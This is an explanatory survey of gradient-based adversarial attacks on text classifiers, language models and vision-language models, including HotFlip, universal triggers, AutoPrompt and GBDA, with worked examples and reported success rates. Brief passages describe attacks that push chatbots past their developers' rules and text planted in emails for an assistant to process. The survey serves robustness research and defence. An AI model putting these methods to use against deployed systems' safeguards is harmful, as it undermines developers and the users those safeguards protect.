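# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on text transformers and on the language side of multimodal models

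## What the attacks act on: tokens, gradients and multimodal architectures

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of vectors, and it underlies most current software that classifies, scores or writes text. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model give a wrong or unwanted output. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker chooses that change by computing the gradient, a list of slopes showing how much the model's error would rise or fall if each number in the input changed slightly. Researchers developed the method on images, where every pixel is a number that can change slightly. Text can't be changed this gradually, since nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "car". Since 2017 researchers have worked out several ways to use gradients on text, and many of the models they now attack take pictures as well as words.

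### From a sentence to vectors

Before a transformer can process text, a separate program called the tokeniser must split it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often pieces of words. Hugging Face's tutorial *Tokenizers* shows how the tokeniser of BERT, a widely used text encoder, handles the sentence "Using a Transformer network is simple". The six words become seven tokens because the vocabulary has no single entry for "Transformer", so the tokeniser splits it into "transform" and "##er" (the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word). The tokeniser then replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary, such as 7993 for "Using" and 11303 and 1200 for the two pieces of "Transformer". It also adds 101 at the start and 102 at the end as boundary markers, so the model receives nine numbers. Some attacks exploit weaknesses in the splitting step itself.

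The token numbers are only labels, so token 170 has no more in common with token 171 than with token 9000. The model therefore replaces each number with an embedding, a vector that training has adjusted to carry some information about how the token is used. The embeddings are stored in a table with one row per token. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a text encoder with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and vectors 512 numbers long, so its table has about 25 million entries. The transformer's layers then mix the vectors, so that the vector for "simple" depends on the words around it. Finally, a classifier turns the result into a score for each class, and a language model turns it into a score for each token that might come next.

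### The gradient at a token

Looking up a row in a table seems a poor place for calculus, but the lookup is also a matrix product. Write a token as a one-hot vector $x$, as long as the vocabulary, with 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. If $E_j$ is row $j$ of the table, the embedding is

$$e = \sum_j x_j E_j .$$

Every term but one is zero, so the sum is the chosen row. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with the rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), the one-hot vector (0, 1, 0) gives the second row, (0, 2). The formula also works for weights other than 0 and 1. Half of the first token and half of the second gives (0.5, 1), which is not the row of any token. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) used this extension, called relaxation, to feed mixtures of tokens to a transformer.

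Because the sum is smooth in $x$, the loss $J$ (which measures the model's error) has a slope in each entry of $x$, including the entries that are now zero. By the chain rule, the slope for token $j$ is the dot product of $E_j$ with the gradient at the embedding. If that gradient is (1, −1) in the toy example, the three slopes are 1, −2 and 2. Replacing the second token with the third turns one entry off and another on, so the first-order estimate of the change in the loss is 2 − (−2) = 4. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for swapping characters and showed that one forward and one backward pass through the model score every possible swap at every position, whereas trying the swaps would take a separate run for each. The estimate is less accurate than trying the swaps, because a gradient describes the loss close to the present input and a token swap moves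 far from it.

### Goals, losses and what the attacker knows

In the classic definition, which Guo and colleagues follow, an adversarial example is an input that the model misclassifies, although it is so close to a correctly classified input that a person would give both the same label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance.

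Accuracy jumps from right to wrong, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so attackers use a continuous loss instead. Ebrahimi and colleagues increase the classifier's training loss. Guo and colleagues decrease a margin loss, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the wrong labels, plus a safety margin, with negative values set to zero. If the correct label scores 5, its nearest rival scores 3 and the margin is 1, the loss is 3. It reaches zero once the rival leads by 1.

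For a language model, the target is usually a piece of text, such as a reply that begins "The weather is fine". In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) add up the model's error on each token of the desired opening, computing each error as if the model had already written the earlier tokens correctly. They also drop the requirement that the attack stay close to an original input, since a user trying to get round a chatbot's training has no original sentence to preserve, and the attack text may be gibberish. The term "adversarial example" now covers attacks with and without this requirement.

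Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system. For the attacks covered here, the weights and the gradients computed from them matter most. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, which may include confidence scores or only a label. In a transfer attack, which falls between the two, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a model whose weights are available and tries it on another model. NIST cites work suggesting that this succeeds because different models learn overlapping decision boundaries.

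### Projected gradient descent, and why it fails on text

The standard attack on images is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out as a general test of robustness. It repeats three steps. The attacker computes the slope of the loss for every pixel value, moves each value a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects the image back into the permitted range by trimming any value that has strayed too far from the original. In symbols,

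$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the trimming. For a targeted attack the attacker steps downhill on the loss for the chosen answer.

The permitted range is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, set it at 2/255 and ran ten rounds. Colour values commonly run from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 118 to 122, a change a viewer would be unlikely to notice. If each step is one level and the slope stays positive, the value rises to 121, then 122, then 123, and the projection returns it to 122.

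Mądry and colleagues based their trust in PGD on experiments. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the altered images lay far apart. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated worse cases might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for defences, though *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that adding momentum to such attacks can strengthen them, so the path taken matters too. The 2017 experiments also indicate how much access to the weights helps an attacker. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy against their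 strongest attacks and 64% against black-box and transfer attacks.

The same step can be applied to a word's embedding. In the toy vocabulary, a step of 0.1 along the signs of the gradient moves the second token from (0, 2) to (0.1, 1.9). The transformer can process that vector and return a score, but no token has that embedding, so no typed text can produce it. Rounding to the nearest token gives back the original token. A step long enough to bring another token nearer goes outside the region where the gradient reliably predicts how the score changes.

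Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training a news classifier on real character swaps protected it better against their attack than training it on noise added to the embeddings. The attack succeeded 98.16% of the time against the original classifier, 87.43% after training on embedding noise, and 69.32% after training on character swaps. The noise moves embeddings to points between tokens, which an attacker cannot send as text.

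Closeness is also harder to define for text than for images. A given difference in brightness means much the same anywhere in a picture, but adding a single token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, as Guo and colleagues note about the word "not".

### Where text enters a multimodal model

In models that combine images and text, the language component's place in the design (the component that processes text) determines what a changed token can affect. Three designs recur in the research on attacks.

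CLIP, built by Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, processes text and images in separate encoders and combines their outputs only in a final similarity score. Its tokeniser puts the text in lower case, and the text encoder passes at most 76 tokens through twelve transformer layers. A linear projection then maps the vector at the end marker into a space shared with the image encoder's output. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how nearly they point the same way. Training on 400 million image-text pairs raised this similarity for true pairs and lowered it for mismatched ones. Because the encoders are separate, an attacker can work on a caption without any picture by driving its vector away from where it started, and the damage carries over to every image the model compares with that caption.

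*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) added a stage in which the image and text inputs interact. Its model, ALBEF, has a twelve-layer image encoder and a six-layer text encoder, followed by a six-layer fusion module. In each fusion layer, cross-attention lets each text token weigh the parts of the image and draw on their features. A small classifier takes the output at the first position and estimates whether the image and text match. ALBEF also computes a CLIP-style similarity before fusion. In retrieval, it uses this similarity to pick a shortlist and the matching score to rank it. A changed token can therefore do harm at either stage, and its effect after fusion depends on the paired image. CLIP and ALBEF are both vision-language encoders, which score or classify image-text pairs but do not generate text.

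A generative vision-language model takes images and text and writes text in reply. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and much-copied example that joins CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, an open chat model. A trained matrix converts the image features into vectors of the same length as Vicuna's word embeddings. The text goes through the ordinary embedding table, and the language model processes both sets of vectors as a single sequence. In the next version, LLaVA-1.5, a two-layer network replaced the matrix; *OnceSelect* (2026) gives its input size as 1,024 and its output size as 4,096. Other models connect images and text differently, some through cross-attention inside the language model, but *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey, still presents LLaVA as proof that a simple connection can work well.

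*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) counts 576 image vectors in LLaVA's input, so a ten-token question makes up less than 2% of the sequence. The image vectors are soft tokens, which can take values that match no word, and an attacker can change them by running PGD on the pixels. The image encoder also matters for transfer, because Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights frozen throughout training, so anyone who downloads CLIP has the exact encoder LLaVA uses.

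In all three designs, the gradient of a single loss reaches both the pixels and the one-hot vectors of the text, so an attacker can change the image, the text, or both in a joint attack.

### What counts as success

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal within stated limits. The limits vary widely. Zhang and colleagues allowed one changed token, Ebrahimi and colleagues a tenth of the characters in a document, and Carlini and colleagues up to thirty tokens, so the rates from these studies can't be compared directly.

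How a study defines success matters as much. Zhang and colleagues changed one token of text in an attack on ALBEF's retrieval of captions for photographs. The attack succeeded on 10.1% of queries when only the top-ranked caption counted, but on 1.1% when the top ten counted. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the classifier to reach a minimum confidence in its wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues counted any occurrence of a forbidden word in the reply, so an attack still counted as a success if the chatbot produced the word and immediately took it back. They found fewer than ten such doubtful cases, but the flaw would matter more in a study where more attacks worked.

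### Who runs these attacks

Most people who run white-box attacks are testing a system, often their own. According to NIST, the main reason to study these attacks is that they test the worst case: a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should survive a weaker one. Such severe tests are justified because researchers have repeatedly published defences that held against mild attacks and failed against stronger ones. NIST cites one study that broke thirteen defences. Carlini and colleagues add that the worst case can be worth knowing even without an attacker, as with a self-driving car that nobody is trying to crash.

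Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who wants a chatbot to break its developer's rules and has no need to hide the attempt, from a malicious third party, who plants text in material, such as an email, that an honest user's assistant will process. The third party may have to keep the attack inconspicuous, which limits the choice of tokens. Researchers have also tried such methods on commercial products. In a case that NIST describes, they trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from it to get past the real one.

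There is much less evidence of criminals using gradients. NIST reports that ID.me, an identity-checking service, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020. The methods included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. NIST also describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. They identified 100 as adversarial, and the attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. Because the researchers examined only uncertain cases, they would have missed any optimised attack that made the classifier confidently wrong.

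## 2017–2020: choosing token swaps from a single gradient

An early way to use gradients on text was to add noise to the word embeddings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, did this while training recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another. For each training text they computed $g$, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the embeddings, and added the shift

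$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

to the embeddings. The shift has a fixed length $\epsilon$ and points in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. They then trained the network to give the correct label anyway. On a set of film reviews, a variant that could also learn from unlabelled reviews cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random noise helped less, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random direction lies almost at right angles to the gradient and barely changes the loss.

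No typed text can produce a shifted embedding, so Miyato and colleagues recommended the method only to make classifiers generalise better, not as a defence. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026), rounding each shifted vector to its nearest token returned the original text.

### The first-order estimate

Ebrahimi and colleagues started instead from the tokens that exist and used the gradient to estimate what each would do to the loss. Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token, $e'$ that of a candidate, and $g$ now the gradient of the loss $J$ at $e$. Close to $e$, the loss is roughly a flat slope, so

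$$J(e') \approx J(e) + (e'-e)\cdot g .$$

The first-order estimate of the change is therefore $(e'-e)\cdot g$, the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the new and old embeddings. As in the earlier three-token example, this equals the slope for the new token's entry in the one-hot vector minus the slope for the old token's entry.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the loss. In this invented example, the current token's embedding is (1.0, 0.2) and the gradient is (−0.5, 1.0). Swapping in candidate A, at (0.8, 0.9), changes the embedding by (−0.2, 0.7), so the estimated change in loss is (−0.2)(−0.5) + (0.7)(1.0) = 0.8. The table gives the same calculation for two more candidates, along with the true changes in loss that a forward pass would find.

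| Candidate | Embedding | Move from current token | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.9) | (−0.2, 0.7) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | (0.2, 0.4) | (−0.8, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | (1.5, 1.6) | (0.5, 1.4) | 1.15 | 0.1 |

C has the highest estimate but is the worst choice. It is about twice as far from the current token as A, and over that distance the loss curves away from the gradient's linear estimate. An attacker who relies on the estimates picks C and gains 0.1. Running the model on all three candidates takes three forward passes, but the attacker can then choose A and gain 0.7.

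Subtracting the old embedding adds the same amount, here 0.3, to every estimate at a given position. An attacker who is only ranking candidates for that position can therefore skip the subtraction and compare $e'\cdot g$. *CamoDocs* (2026), on planting misleading documents where a language model will retrieve them, still uses this shortcut. The subtraction does matter when the attacker compares swaps at different positions, because each position has its own current token and gradient.

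### How far to trust the estimate

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) checked the estimate against the real change in loss in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, a follow-up on translation software. In every word of each German test sentence, they made the character swap with the largest estimated increase in loss, then compared the sum of the estimates with the true increase. The rank correlation was 0.61, and the estimates varied less than the true changes. That is good enough to sort candidates roughly, but the correlation may slightly overstate the estimate's accuracy, because longer sentences contain more swaps and so tend to have larger totals on both measures.

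*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) measured how much re-scoring helps by counting the character swaps needed to change an abusive-comment classifier's output label. Random swapping needed 56 on average, and HotFlip with a beam of ten needed 4.5. A version that used the gradient to discard poor candidates and then ran the classifier on the rest needed 3.2, even with a beam of three, but each attack took nearly three times as long. Most of the improvement over random swapping therefore came from the gradient, and re-scoring added a smaller gain.

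More recently, *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found a noisier signal in a transformer, Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. It searched for prompts that strongly activate particular internal features of the model, drawing replacement tokens from the 1,024 with the best estimates and recording which ones helped. Tokens near the top of that list helped only slightly more often than those near the bottom, but when they did help, the gains were disproportionately large. The estimate also undervalued many punctuation and formatting tokens. *GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes such errors to distance, as with candidate C, and restricts its search to tokens near the current one. In practice, the gradient is useful for producing a shortlist, which has to be long enough to include good replacements that the gradient ranks low.

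### Searching for several swaps

One swap is often not enough, and the best pair of swaps need not contain the best single swap. HotFlip therefore uses beam search. At each step, it computes a fresh gradient for each of the $b$ most promising altered texts, extends them by one more swap and keeps the best $b$ results. With a budget of $r$ swaps, this takes $O(br)$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every possible swap with its own forward pass would take $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 96, a beam of ten and a budget of 20 swaps, the gradient method takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while testing every swap takes about 3.84 million forward passes.

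The original HotFlip ranked each sequence of swaps by adding up the estimates for all its swaps, so an early error stayed in the total. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues got better results by adding only the estimate for the next swap to the true loss reached so far, which the search computes anyway.

### HotFlip on news stories and film reviews

HotFlip's main target was a character-level news classifier, so each token here is a single character. Convolutional layers turned the letters of each word into a vector, and a recurrent network combined the vectors and assigned the story to one of four classes: world, sports, business, or science and technology. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained it on 120,000 stories. The attack used a beam search of width ten and could change up to a tenth of the characters. It could also insert or delete characters, which HotFlip treats as a series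 of replacements because every later letter in the word shifts by one place. HotFlip did not allow changes that turned one known word into another, which made the text less likely to take on a new meaning.

The attacker needed to change only 4.18% of the characters on average to make the classifier wrong with at least 50% confidence. Even when the wrong answer had to reach 90% confidence, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the stories. Changing one letter in the word "mood" switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto's centenary from "world", at 57% confidence, to "science and technology", at 95%. The alterations affected people much less, lowering the median accuracy of paid annotators from 87.49% to 85.71%.

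Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed the weakness to how the network builds word vectors from letters. It produces a vector for any string, including a misspelling, and that vector may be close to those of unrelated words. When one letter of "local" was changed, its nearest neighbours included "moral" and "coral". A model with a fixed vocabulary would have treated the misspelling as an unknown word.

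Attacks on whole words succeeded far less often. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's label, so a fair attack has to preserve the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded very common words and other forms of the same word. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Some were odd. In one scathing review, replacing a mildly positive word with a strongly positive one changed the label. The low count reflects the strict rules as much as the classifier, so it doesn't establish that word-level models were safe.

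### Attacks with a particular goal

The translation study also found that if the aim is only to ruin a translation, random typing errors do almost as much damage as errors chosen using the gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation out of 100. The French-to-English system scored 37.54 on clean text. Inserting one character into every word lowered the score to 4.85 when the insertions were random and 4.74 when they were chosen using the gradient.

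The gap between the gradient-based and random attacks widened when the attacker wanted a specific error. To remove a chosen word from the translation of a French sentence, the gradient-based attack changed 1.9 characters on average, while the random attack changed 7.7 and ran the system about four times as often. Forcing a chosen word into the translation was harder. The attack did best when the new word was already the system's second choice, and for the hundredth choice the success rate was less than a tenth as high. Such specific errors can matter more than gibberish. The study cites a case in which Facebook's software translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested the man who had posted it. The system had confused two words that differ by one character, with no attacker involved.

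### Training on token swaps

HotFlip finds swaps quickly enough to be used in adversarial training as well as in attacks. In this kind of training, the developer attacks the model as it learns and adds the altered texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. As described earlier, this cut the attack's success rate on the news classifier from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on random character changes left the rate at 95.63%. Training on HotFlip's swaps also slightly lowered the error rate on unaltered stories, from 8.27% to 7.65%.

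A success rate of 69% is still very high. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed it to the training attack being weaker than the test attack. To save time, the training attack computed a single gradient and made all its swaps at once, changing a fifth of the characters, whereas the test attack ran a full beam search.

The translation system appeared to do much better, but the test used the same fast attack as the training. Training with one gradient-chosen edit in every word raised the French system's BLEU score under that attack from 5.36 to 31.94 and barely changed its score on clean text, though it took three times as long as normal training. It did little against heavy random noise, where the score rose only from 4.75 to 7.78. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added natural typing errors and random noise to the training mix, the score on random noise reached 34.42, and the system kept most of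 its resistance to the gradient attack.

### One trigger for every input

HotFlip needs a new search for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for universal triggers, their term for short token sequences that cause the same error whatever text follows them. Anyone can copy a trigger and use it without gradients, computing power or any access to the model beyond sending it text.

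The search minimises the average loss for the answer that the attacker wants:

$$\min_{t_{adv}}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\tilde y,\, f(t_{adv};t)\big)\right].$$

Here $t_{adv}$ is the trigger, $t$ a text drawn from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, $f$ the model and $\tilde y$ the wrong answer. The attacker starts with a filler such as "the" repeated three times, puts it in front of a batch of texts, and averages the gradient at each trigger position over the batch. The update for position $i$ then uses HotFlip's estimate:

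$$\arg\min_{e'_i\in\mathcal{V}}\; (e'_i-e_{adv_i})\cdot\nabla_{e_{adv_i}}\mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all token embeddings. The attacker now looks for the most negative estimate, because the loss measures the distance from the wrong answer. Averaging matters because a token that fools the model on one review may do nothing on the next, and only effects common to the batch survive.

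Wallace and colleagues took the tokens with the best estimates at each position, for example the top twenty, ran the model with each one on the current batch, and kept the sequences with the lowest loss. Testing more candidates improved the results greatly. They also tried a method from image attacks, taking a small gradient step and rounding to the nearest token embedding, but it converged more slowly.

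A three-word trigger cut a recurrent classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another cut its accuracy on negative ones from 86.6% to 23.6%. The search excluded words that express sentiment, since an insult before a favourable review might legitimately change its label. Longer triggers were more effective, with accuracy on positive reviews falling from 46% with one trigger word to 13% with ten.

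A further test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Adding a single word in front of the hypothesis reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to below 2% in all three models tested. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell much less, by between 8 and 19 percentage points on average.

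### How well triggers transfer

One of the three SNLI models was not used in the search, but its accuracy on entailment pairs fell as far as that of the others. Transfer was less consistent in reading comprehension, where a model must pick out the words in a paragraph that answer a question. Wallace and colleagues built a trigger containing "new york" to make that the answer to any "where" question. It succeeded 46.7% of the time on the model used in the search and between 5.9% and 9.4% on three others. A trigger optimised on two separately trained copies of the original model succeeded 30.7% of the time on one of these three and 14.4% on another, but only 8.4% on the last. For GPT-2, an early transformer language model from OpenAI, a trigger found on the version with 117 million parameters also caused a version three times as large to produce offensive text.

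Later studies confirmed that triggers can transfer from older networks to transformers. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, found trigger words on a recurrent model and tried them on ELECTRA, a small transformer built like BERT. The triggers lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 90% to 26%, while random words lowered it to 71%. Accuracy on contradiction pairs fell only from 91% to 84%. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, also searched for triggers on a recurrent network, and these lowered a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy by 14 to 51 percentage points. In both studies, the models were trained on the same dataset, which favours transfer. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reports inconsistent results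 for chat models.

The original triggers are also easy to spot. Song and colleagues noted that the words in one of them appeared an average of 14 times each in the training data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. They made their triggers less conspicuous by running the gradient search on the input of a text generator, so that every candidate was close to a phrase. Survey participants judged these triggers natural 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the older kind and 83% for real text. The new triggers were somewhat less effective, with eight-word triggers reducing accuracy on positive reviews to 27%, compared with 16% for the older method.

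A recent rerun raises doubt about how much the gradient contributes. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared gradient search with drawing words at random and keeping those that did the most damage. On positive reviews, random search lowered accuracy from 91% to 11%, and gradient search lowered it to 9%. The gap was wider on negative reviews, where accuracy fell to 20% with random search and 9% with gradient search. However, these triggers contained openly positive or negative words, which Wallace and colleagues had forbidden. Effective triggers are easy to find when such words are allowed, so the comparison provides little evidence about the harder task of finding triggers without them.

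### What triggers revealed about the data

The SNLI triggers worked so well because of how annotators wrote the dataset. When asked to contradict a sentence, they often used words like "no", so such words appear mostly in contradictions, and a model can score well by learning that link. Wallace and colleagues used word counts to rank the words in the hypotheses by how strongly each was associated with a label, and the triggers ranked near the top. They then put the words most typical of contradictions in front of entailment pairs, without a gradient search. Each of three such words cut one model's accuracy on those pairs to below 4%.

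The same reliance on giveaway words explains why contradiction pairs were harder to attack. Verma and Agarwal point out that these pairs already contain many such words, which a trigger has to outweigh. Wallace and colleagues suggest that word overlap also matters, because models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap with an unseen sentence.

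The reading comprehension triggers seem to have worked because the model had learned to look for a phrase of the right type and made little use of the rest of the question. When every question was cut down to its first word, the model answered "where?" with the planted "new york" every time. How often words appear next to answers did not explain the triggers. Some trigger tokens do often appear there, as "because" does for "why" questions, but triggers assembled from such words were weak.

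If the flaw is in the training data, adding more data may fix it. Verma and Agarwal trained ELECTRA further on 6,000 SNLI examples, half of them with triggers spread evenly over the three labels, so that the trigger words no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on entailment pairs with triggers returned to 90%. They did not search for new triggers against the retrained model, which would have been a harder test. Arockiaraj and colleagues alternated between generating triggers and retraining, which raised a sentiment classifier's accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%.

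### AutoPrompt: the same search without an attack

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the trigger search to help a model give correct answers. It worked with BERT and RoBERTa, transformers trained to fill in missing words. Such a model can classify a film review without further training if a sentence like "this movie was ___" is added to the end. The review is classified by whether the model's most likely words for the blank are positive or negative. The result depends heavily on the wording of the added text, which AutoPrompt uses the gradient to choose.

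The prompt consists of the input, a few trigger tokens shared by all inputs, and the blank. At each step the search ranks the vocabulary for one trigger position and keeps the best $k$ tokens:

$$\mathcal{V}_{cand} = \underset{w\in\mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\left[\,w_{in}\cdot\nabla\log p(y\mid x_{prompt})\right],$$

where $w_{in}$ is the embedding of token $w$ and $y$ the correct label. This is HotFlip's estimate without the constant term, pointed at the right answer. Ranking costs about one forward and one backward pass. The search then runs the model $k$ more times, once for each candidate, and keeps the prompt that does best, which guards against the error that candidate C illustrates. Shin and colleagues used a $k$ of 10 to 100 and scored the candidates on different examples from those that supplied the gradient. Greedy coordinate gradient, the 2023 attack on chat models, has the same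 two stages.

The prompts raised RoBERTa's accuracy at labelling film reviews from 85.2% with a prompt written by hand to 91.4%, and BERT's from 63.2% to 82.3%. The best prompt for RoBERTa followed the review with the incoherent phrase "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

Shin and colleagues also used AutoPrompt to measure how many facts BERT had stored. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) had argued that any single prompt gives only a lower bound on this number, because the model may have stored a fact but fail to produce it when the prompt is badly phrased. Handwritten prompts retrieved 31.1% of the facts in a standard test, the best single prompts from Jiang and colleagues' method retrieved 34.1%, and AutoPrompt's retrieved 43.3%. Results varied widely by type of fact. AutoPrompt raised the score from under 1% to 55% for the genre of music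 that an artist plays, but lowered it from 74% to 40% for capital cities, since "is the capital of" is already hard to improve on.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, questioned whether BERT really knew the extra answers. AutoPrompt tunes its prompts on other facts of the same kind, and those facts have patterns. For example, 72% of the training answers about continents were "Antarctica". A simple word-counting classifier trained only on those facts, with no language model, got 24.6% of the test right. Zhong and colleagues then replaced BERT's embeddings with random ones, and AutoPrompt still found prompts that produced some correct answers. Part of the improvement therefore came from the search, so the score is no longer a reliable lower bound on the model's knowledge.

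They also dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of real tokens. Ordinary gradient descent on free vectors in the embedding space raised the score to 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt's published prompts in the same test. Anyone who controls the model's input layer, as a researcher does, can use vectors that match no word.

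## 2021–2022: optimising a distribution over tokens

An attacker who can send only text has to turn optimised vectors back into tokens. In 2021 Guo and colleagues published a method for this called GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack). It assigns a probability to every vocabulary token at each position in the text, adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, and then samples text from them.

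### The attacks to beat

At the time, the most successful attacks on text classifiers used no gradients. These query-based attacks proposed substitute words, ran the classifier on each altered text, and kept the substitutes that lowered its score for the correct label. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) later compared them with gradient-based attacks on a BERT model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. When attacks could change up to a quarter of the words, the gradient-based HotFlip succeeded on 56% of the sentences, while the query-based TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE succeeded on 83% to 87%. Against RoBERTa, HotFlip succeeded on only 23%.

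Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. The attack deletes each word in turn to find the ones that most affect the classifier's score. Starting with the most important word, it tries replacements with similar embeddings. Researchers had already adjusted these embeddings to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. TextFooler rejects a replacement that is a different part of speech or changes the sentence's vector too much, and it stops when the classifier's label changes.

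*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes substitute words from BERT's own predictions, which fit the context. It leaves the original word visible to BERT so that the suggestions stay closer in meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would find "dog" just as likely. On Yelp, a set of customer reviews, BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, with 273 queries per review. TextFooler cut it to 6.6%, but changed 12.8% of the words and needed 743 queries. BERT-Attack works better when it starts with the most important words. On pairs of sentences from MNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI, this order left 7.9% accuracy, compared with 20.2% when the words were chosen at random. According to *Breaking BERT* (2025), BAE also uses BERT's suggestions, but can insert tokens as well as replace them.

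Guo and colleagues saw several weaknesses in this approach. The attacks change one word at a time, so an early choice limits the later ones. Words that the tokeniser splits into several pieces take more computation, because the attacker has to combine suggestions for each piece. Ten suggestions for each of three pieces make 1,000 combinations to rank. The attacks also need the classifier's scores, which a real service may not reveal. And BERT-Attack still left BERT with 10.6% accuracy on AG News, a set of short news stories in four classes, whereas attacks on image classifiers routinely reduce accuracy to zero. Guo and colleagues thought a search guided by gradients could close this gap.

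### From scores to mixtures of tokens

GBDA stores its probabilities as a table of scores, $\Theta$, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns a row into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. At the start, the original token in each row has a score of 12 or 15, and all the others have 0. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so with a score of 12 the probability of keeping the original token is

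$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12}+30{,}521} \approx \frac{162{,}755}{193{,}276} \approx 0.84 .$$

With a score of 15, the original token's probability is about 0.99. If an attacker drew a 43-token text from these starting tables, about seven tokens would change with a score of 12, and usually none with a score of 15. The higher score keeps the text closer to the original but slows the search, because the gradient for a token's score is proportional to the weight the token already has.

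The aim is to adjust the scores until texts drawn from the table fool the classifier on average. But drawing a token is an abrupt choice, and a small change in a score usually leaves the choice as it was, so the loss has no useful slope. GBDA therefore uses relaxation and gives the model a weighted mean of token embeddings at each position. If the weights were simply the probabilities, the model would often receive a blend of many tokens, unlike anything in real text. GBDA instead draws random weights that tend to favour one token, using a method called Gumbel-softmax:

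$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T\big)} .$$

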